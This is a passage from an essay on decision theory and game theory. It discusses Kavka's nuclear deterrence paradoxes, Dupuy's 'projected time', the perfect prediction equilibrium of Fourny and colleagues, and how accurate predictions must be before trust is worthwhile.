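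Kavka's next paradox is that a rational and morally good leader cannot intend to retaliate. A leader who is disposed to retaliate despite conclusive moral reasons against it either doesn't treat those reasons as conclusive, and so isn't good, or does, and so isn't rational. A vengeful leader could form the intention, so being good can prevent someone from doing the right thing. One reply is that the disposition to retaliate is rational because it serves the leader's aims. Kavka agrees that it is rational in that sense, but says it is also irrational because it conflicts with the leader's own view of the reasons for retaliating.

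Lewis considers a different reply, that to give yourself an intention you would have to give yourself a desire to carry it out, and retaliating would then be a rational way to satisfy that desire. He answers that the new desire would not fit with your other desires, so acting on it would be rational only in a minimal sense.

The remaining paradox is that good leaders might have a duty to corrupt themselves, perhaps through re-education that would make them vengeful. An obvious objection is that bluffing is more likely to work. Kavka replies that a leader can try both, and that a leader who is already vengeful might have a duty not to reform. Thomas Nagel had argued that nobody can justifiably sacrifice their moral integrity, because doing what is justified preserves it. Kavka answers that someone can be right to start a process that later makes them a worse person.

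Lewis thinks these paradoxes are coherent but have nothing to do with real nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a leader would not know how much of the country was left or whether a counterattack might help save it, and so could never know that retaliation was useless. An intention to retaliate only if it seemed right would be frightening enough to deter an enemy. Some theorists argue that the weapons deter attacks whatever anyone intends. *MAD Made World*, an essay in the journal Inference, quotes Lewis's version of this argument, "You don't tangle with tigers". These claims are about real weapons and enemies, so they don't solve the problem for Kavka's imagined nation.

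Kavka calls deterrent intentions "self-stultifying", because a successful one prevents the circumstances in which anyone would act on it. The leader plans to retaliate if attacked, and the plan succeeds by preventing the attack. In the two gates case, the traveller's plan has no such condition, and the guard blocks what the traveller wants to do. The leader has trouble only in forming the intention and is glad never to carry it out, whereas the traveller can easily form an intention but gains almost nothing by acting on it.

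If the attack comes, a leader who follows EDT or CDT and wants to save lives will not retaliate, since retaliating would only add 50 million deaths. An updateless leader who expected the enemy to predict the leader's policy would retaliate, because before the attack, a policy of retaliating had the lower expected number of deaths. Retaliating is much harder to accept than drinking the toxin, which harms only the agent.

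### A promise game

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy asks which outcomes everyone could correctly foresee. His *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* contrasts two views of time. On the ordinary view, the future branches, and a warning describes a branch that people can still avoid. In what he calls "projected time", the future is fixed and people act on their knowledge of it. The foreseen future must then be a fixed point, like a public forecast that comes true after people respond to it. Dupuy rules out any outcome that someone would prevent if they foresaw it, because nobody can correctly foresee such an outcome.

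*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) applies this idea to a simple exchange. Peter decides whether to trust Mary. If he does, she decides whether to repay or betray his trust.

| Outcome | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter doesn't trust Mary | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts Mary and she repays him | 1 | 1 |
| Peter trusts Mary and she betrays him | −1 | 2 |

Game theorists usually solve such games backwards. If Mary gets to choose, she will betray Peter, because she prefers 2 to 1. Peter can see this, so he doesn't trust her, and they both get 0. Gauthier's two farmers fail to help each other for the same reason.

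Under perfect prediction, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Suppose that everyone correctly foresees betrayal.
2. Peter foresees that he will get −1, and he can get 0 by not trusting Mary.
3. He therefore doesn't trust her, so she cannot betray him, which contradicts the first step.
4. With betrayal ruled out, trusting Mary leads to repayment, which is worth 1 to Peter.
5. He trusts her and she repays him. Foreseeing this gives him no reason to do anything else.

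When Mary's turn comes, she reasons that if she were going to betray Peter, he would have foreseen it and not trusted her. Fourny and colleagues call people who think like this "one-boxer rational". But Mary can see that Peter has trusted her, so her choice is closer to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A follower of EDT would therefore betray Peter if there were even a tiny chance that he had misjudged her. An updateless Mary repays him, because if Peter predicts accurately, a policy of repaying is worth 1 and a policy of betrayal is worth 0.

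### The perfect prediction equilibrium

To solve larger games, Fourny and colleagues start with the first move and work forwards. At each point the game reaches, they apply two rules to the player whose turn it is:

- Discard an outcome if a different move would guarantee the player something better, whatever happened afterwards.
- If every remaining outcome of one move is better for the player than every remaining outcome of the other moves, the player makes that move. Discard the outcomes of the others.

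Outcomes stay discarded for the rest of the game. Whatever is left at the end is the perfect prediction equilibrium.

In one of their examples, a referee adds dollars to a pile one at a time. Peter and Mary take turns choosing whether to take the pile, which ends the game, or leave it. Here is a version with five dollars, in which the player who doesn't take the pile may also get something.

| How the game ends | Peter gets | Mary gets |
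|---|---|---|
| Peter takes $1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mary takes $2 | 0 | 2 |
| Peter takes $3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary takes $4 | 2 | 4 |
| Peter takes $5 | 5 | 3 |

Mary would take $4 instead of waiting for $3, so Peter would take $3 before she could. The same reasoning applies backwards to each earlier turn, so Peter takes the first dollar and Mary gets nothing.

Under the two rules, Mary cannot take $2, because Peter would have foreseen it and taken $1. Every other outcome of leaving the first dollar gives him at least $2, so he leaves it. Mary then leaves the $2. She cannot take $4 either, because Peter would have taken $3. The game goes on until Peter takes $5 and Mary gets $3.

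Fourny and colleagues prove that exactly one such equilibrium exists in every finite game in which players can see all earlier moves, nothing depends on chance, and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. At least one outcome always survives, because no other move can guarantee a player something better than their best remaining outcome. Only one move can survive at each turn. If outcomes survived after two different moves, the worst of them for the player would be worse than everything left after the other move, so the rules would have discarded it.

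They also prove that no other outcome is better for every player than the equilibrium. If there were one, the rules must have discarded it because some player could guarantee themselves more. But the equilibrium gives that player even less, so the rules would have discarded the equilibrium too.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extended the idea to games in which players choose at the same time. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) extended it to games in which players can see some earlier moves but not others. Each of these games has either one equilibrium or none. When a symmetric game with simultaneous choices has an equilibrium, it matches what Douglas Hofstadter called "superrationality". Superrational players know that they will all reason to the same choice, so they compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike. Susan and Roberto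 would both work hard on their joint project.

### Deterrence under perfect prediction

Trust and deterrence turn out very differently under these rules. Suppose an attacker moves first, and the defender can then retaliate.

| Outcome | Attacker gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack without retaliation | 1 | −5 |
| Attack with retaliation | −10 | −6 |

By backward induction, the defender would not retaliate, so the attacker attacks. Perfect prediction gives the same result. Its rules exclude retaliation because an attacker who foresaw it would stay at home, and attacking is then worth 1 to the attacker.

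If the defender is vengeful, so that retaliating is worth −4 to it instead of −6, an attacker who reasons backwards expects retaliation and doesn't attack. Under the two rules, the attacker still attacks, and the defender doesn't retaliate even though it would prefer to. Fourny and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium doesn't always leave both players better off than backward reasoning does, and here it leaves the defender 5 worse off.

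The two gates case gives a stranger result if the guard moves first and the traveller can see where the guard is. To avoid ties, let meeting the guard be worth 1 at East and 0 at West. Under backward induction, the guard stays at East and the traveller leaves by West with 80. Under the two rules, the traveller cannot leave by East while the guard is at West, because the guard would have foreseen this and stayed at East, limiting the loss to 80. So if the guard goes West, the traveller must go there too. The guard prefers this outcome to all others and therefore goes West, and the traveller follows despite seeing the guard there.

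These results depend on more than the assumption that other players would have foreseen a different choice. On that assumption alone, the defender can reason that if it were going to retaliate, the attacker would have known and stayed at home. This is a good reason to be someone who would retaliate, and an updateless defender facing an accurate attacker would adopt that policy and get 0. The two rules don't let the defender use this reason, because they discard retaliation if foreseeing it would prevent it from happening. In the promise game this difference doesn't matter, because betrayal would have led to an outcome that Mary likes less than repayment.

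Dupuy sees a similar problem for nuclear deterrence. In projected time, anything not part of the present or future is impossible. If deterrence worked perfectly, nuclear war would not be part of the future, so it would be impossible and could not frighten anyone. His solution is that the future contains the war as an accident with a small probability, ε. Deterrence then works with probability 1 − ε, but would not work at all if ε were zero.

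It is hard to see why a one-in-a-billion chance of war should deter people if a zero chance would not. On the ordinary view of time, the problem doesn't arise, because "If we attack, they will retaliate" can be true and can deter an attacker even if nobody ever attacks. Dupuy's view also has a troubling moral consequence, which he accepts. Dupuy (2021) argues in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* that if there is no gap between the possible and the actual, a state able to kill a billion people has in a sense already killed them.

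### Would the other player have known?

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. When Mary reasons this way about what would happen if she betrayed Peter, she holds his strategy and expectations fixed. Fourny explains that under perfect prediction, she instead assumes that if she had chosen differently, Peter would have anticipated that choice.

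Fourny and colleagues point out that two things can depend on each other without either causing the other, as with measurements of entangled particles. They don't claim that Mary can change the past. A causal decision theorist can accept both points and still betray Peter, just as they can still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

Spohn, writing about games in which the players' acts are correlated, suggests that such acts may have a common cause. This could explain why Peter's expectation would follow Mary's choice so closely. If both apply the same theory, and each knows that the other does, then a theory that recommended betrayal to Mary would also have led Peter to expect it. But Mary might depart from the theory through carelessness or a sudden change of mind, which Peter would not have foreseen. So it is more plausible that Peter's expectation would follow a change in the theory's recommendation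 than that it would follow every choice Mary could make.

Fourny and colleagues add that prediction need not be perfect, as long as the players believe it is. That belief is enough for them to reach the equilibrium once, but it may not last. If Mary betrays someone who trusted her, she will learn that people can misjudge her and that betrayal gives her a payoff of 2.

The usual approach has a problem of its own, known as the backward induction paradox. In the game with the pile of dollars, Mary faces a pile of $2 only if Peter has left the first dollar, which a rational Peter supposedly never does. Yet the theory predicts her choice by assuming that she still expects him to be rational on his next turn. The perfect prediction equilibrium avoids this by making no claims about what players would do at points the game never reaches, but it therefore offers no guidance to a player who unexpectedly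 reaches one.

*Logical Time*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes two agents who predict each other as competing to reason later, so that each can respond to the other's conclusion. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, as if each had reasoned after the other. Sometimes it is better to go first. When two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver whom everyone knows to be committed to going straight can make the other swerve. If both commit, they crash, much as two agents who both insist on 60% of the money reach no agreement.

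### When players make mistakes

If Peter can be wrong about Mary, the argument that ruled out betrayal no longer works. He may trust her because he expects her to repay him, and lose 1 when she doesn't. So the players need to know how accurate his predictions are.

Suppose that Peter predicts correctly with probability a, whether or not Mary would repay him, and trusts her only if he expects repayment. Being someone who repays is worth a to Mary, and being someone who betrays is worth 2(1 − a). Repaying is better if

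a > 2(1 − a), so a > 2/3

If Peter's predictions are 90% accurate, repaying has an expected payoff of 0.9 and betraying has one of 0.2. At 60% accuracy, the expected payoffs are 0.6 for repaying and 0.8 for betraying. An updateless Mary therefore repays only if Peter is right more than two-thirds of the time. A follower of EDT would use the same threshold if she had to choose before learning whether Peter had trusted her.

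Like the driver who meets Parfit's hitchhiker, Peter should act on his predictions only if enough people are honest. If his predictions are 80% accurate, more than one person in five must be honest for him to gain on average by trusting those he expects to repay him.

Fourny notes that Halpern and Pass's translucent players lie between the two extremes. Suppose Peter trusts Mary unless he notices that she plans to betray him, and he notices such a plan with probability α. Repaying is then worth 1 to her and planning to betray him is worth 2(1 − α), so she should repay if α is above one half. This threshold is lower than two-thirds because Peter never mistakenly refuses to trust an honest Mary.

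Weber's *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (2016) also finds a threshold in Newcomb's problem, by treating it as a game in which the agent is unsure who moves first. With the usual prizes, an agent who cares only about expected money should take one box if there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the predictor will fill the boxes after seeing the choice. Mary needs Peter to be much more reliable than that, because betraying him would double her payoff, while taking the second box adds only $1,000 to a possible $1,000,000.
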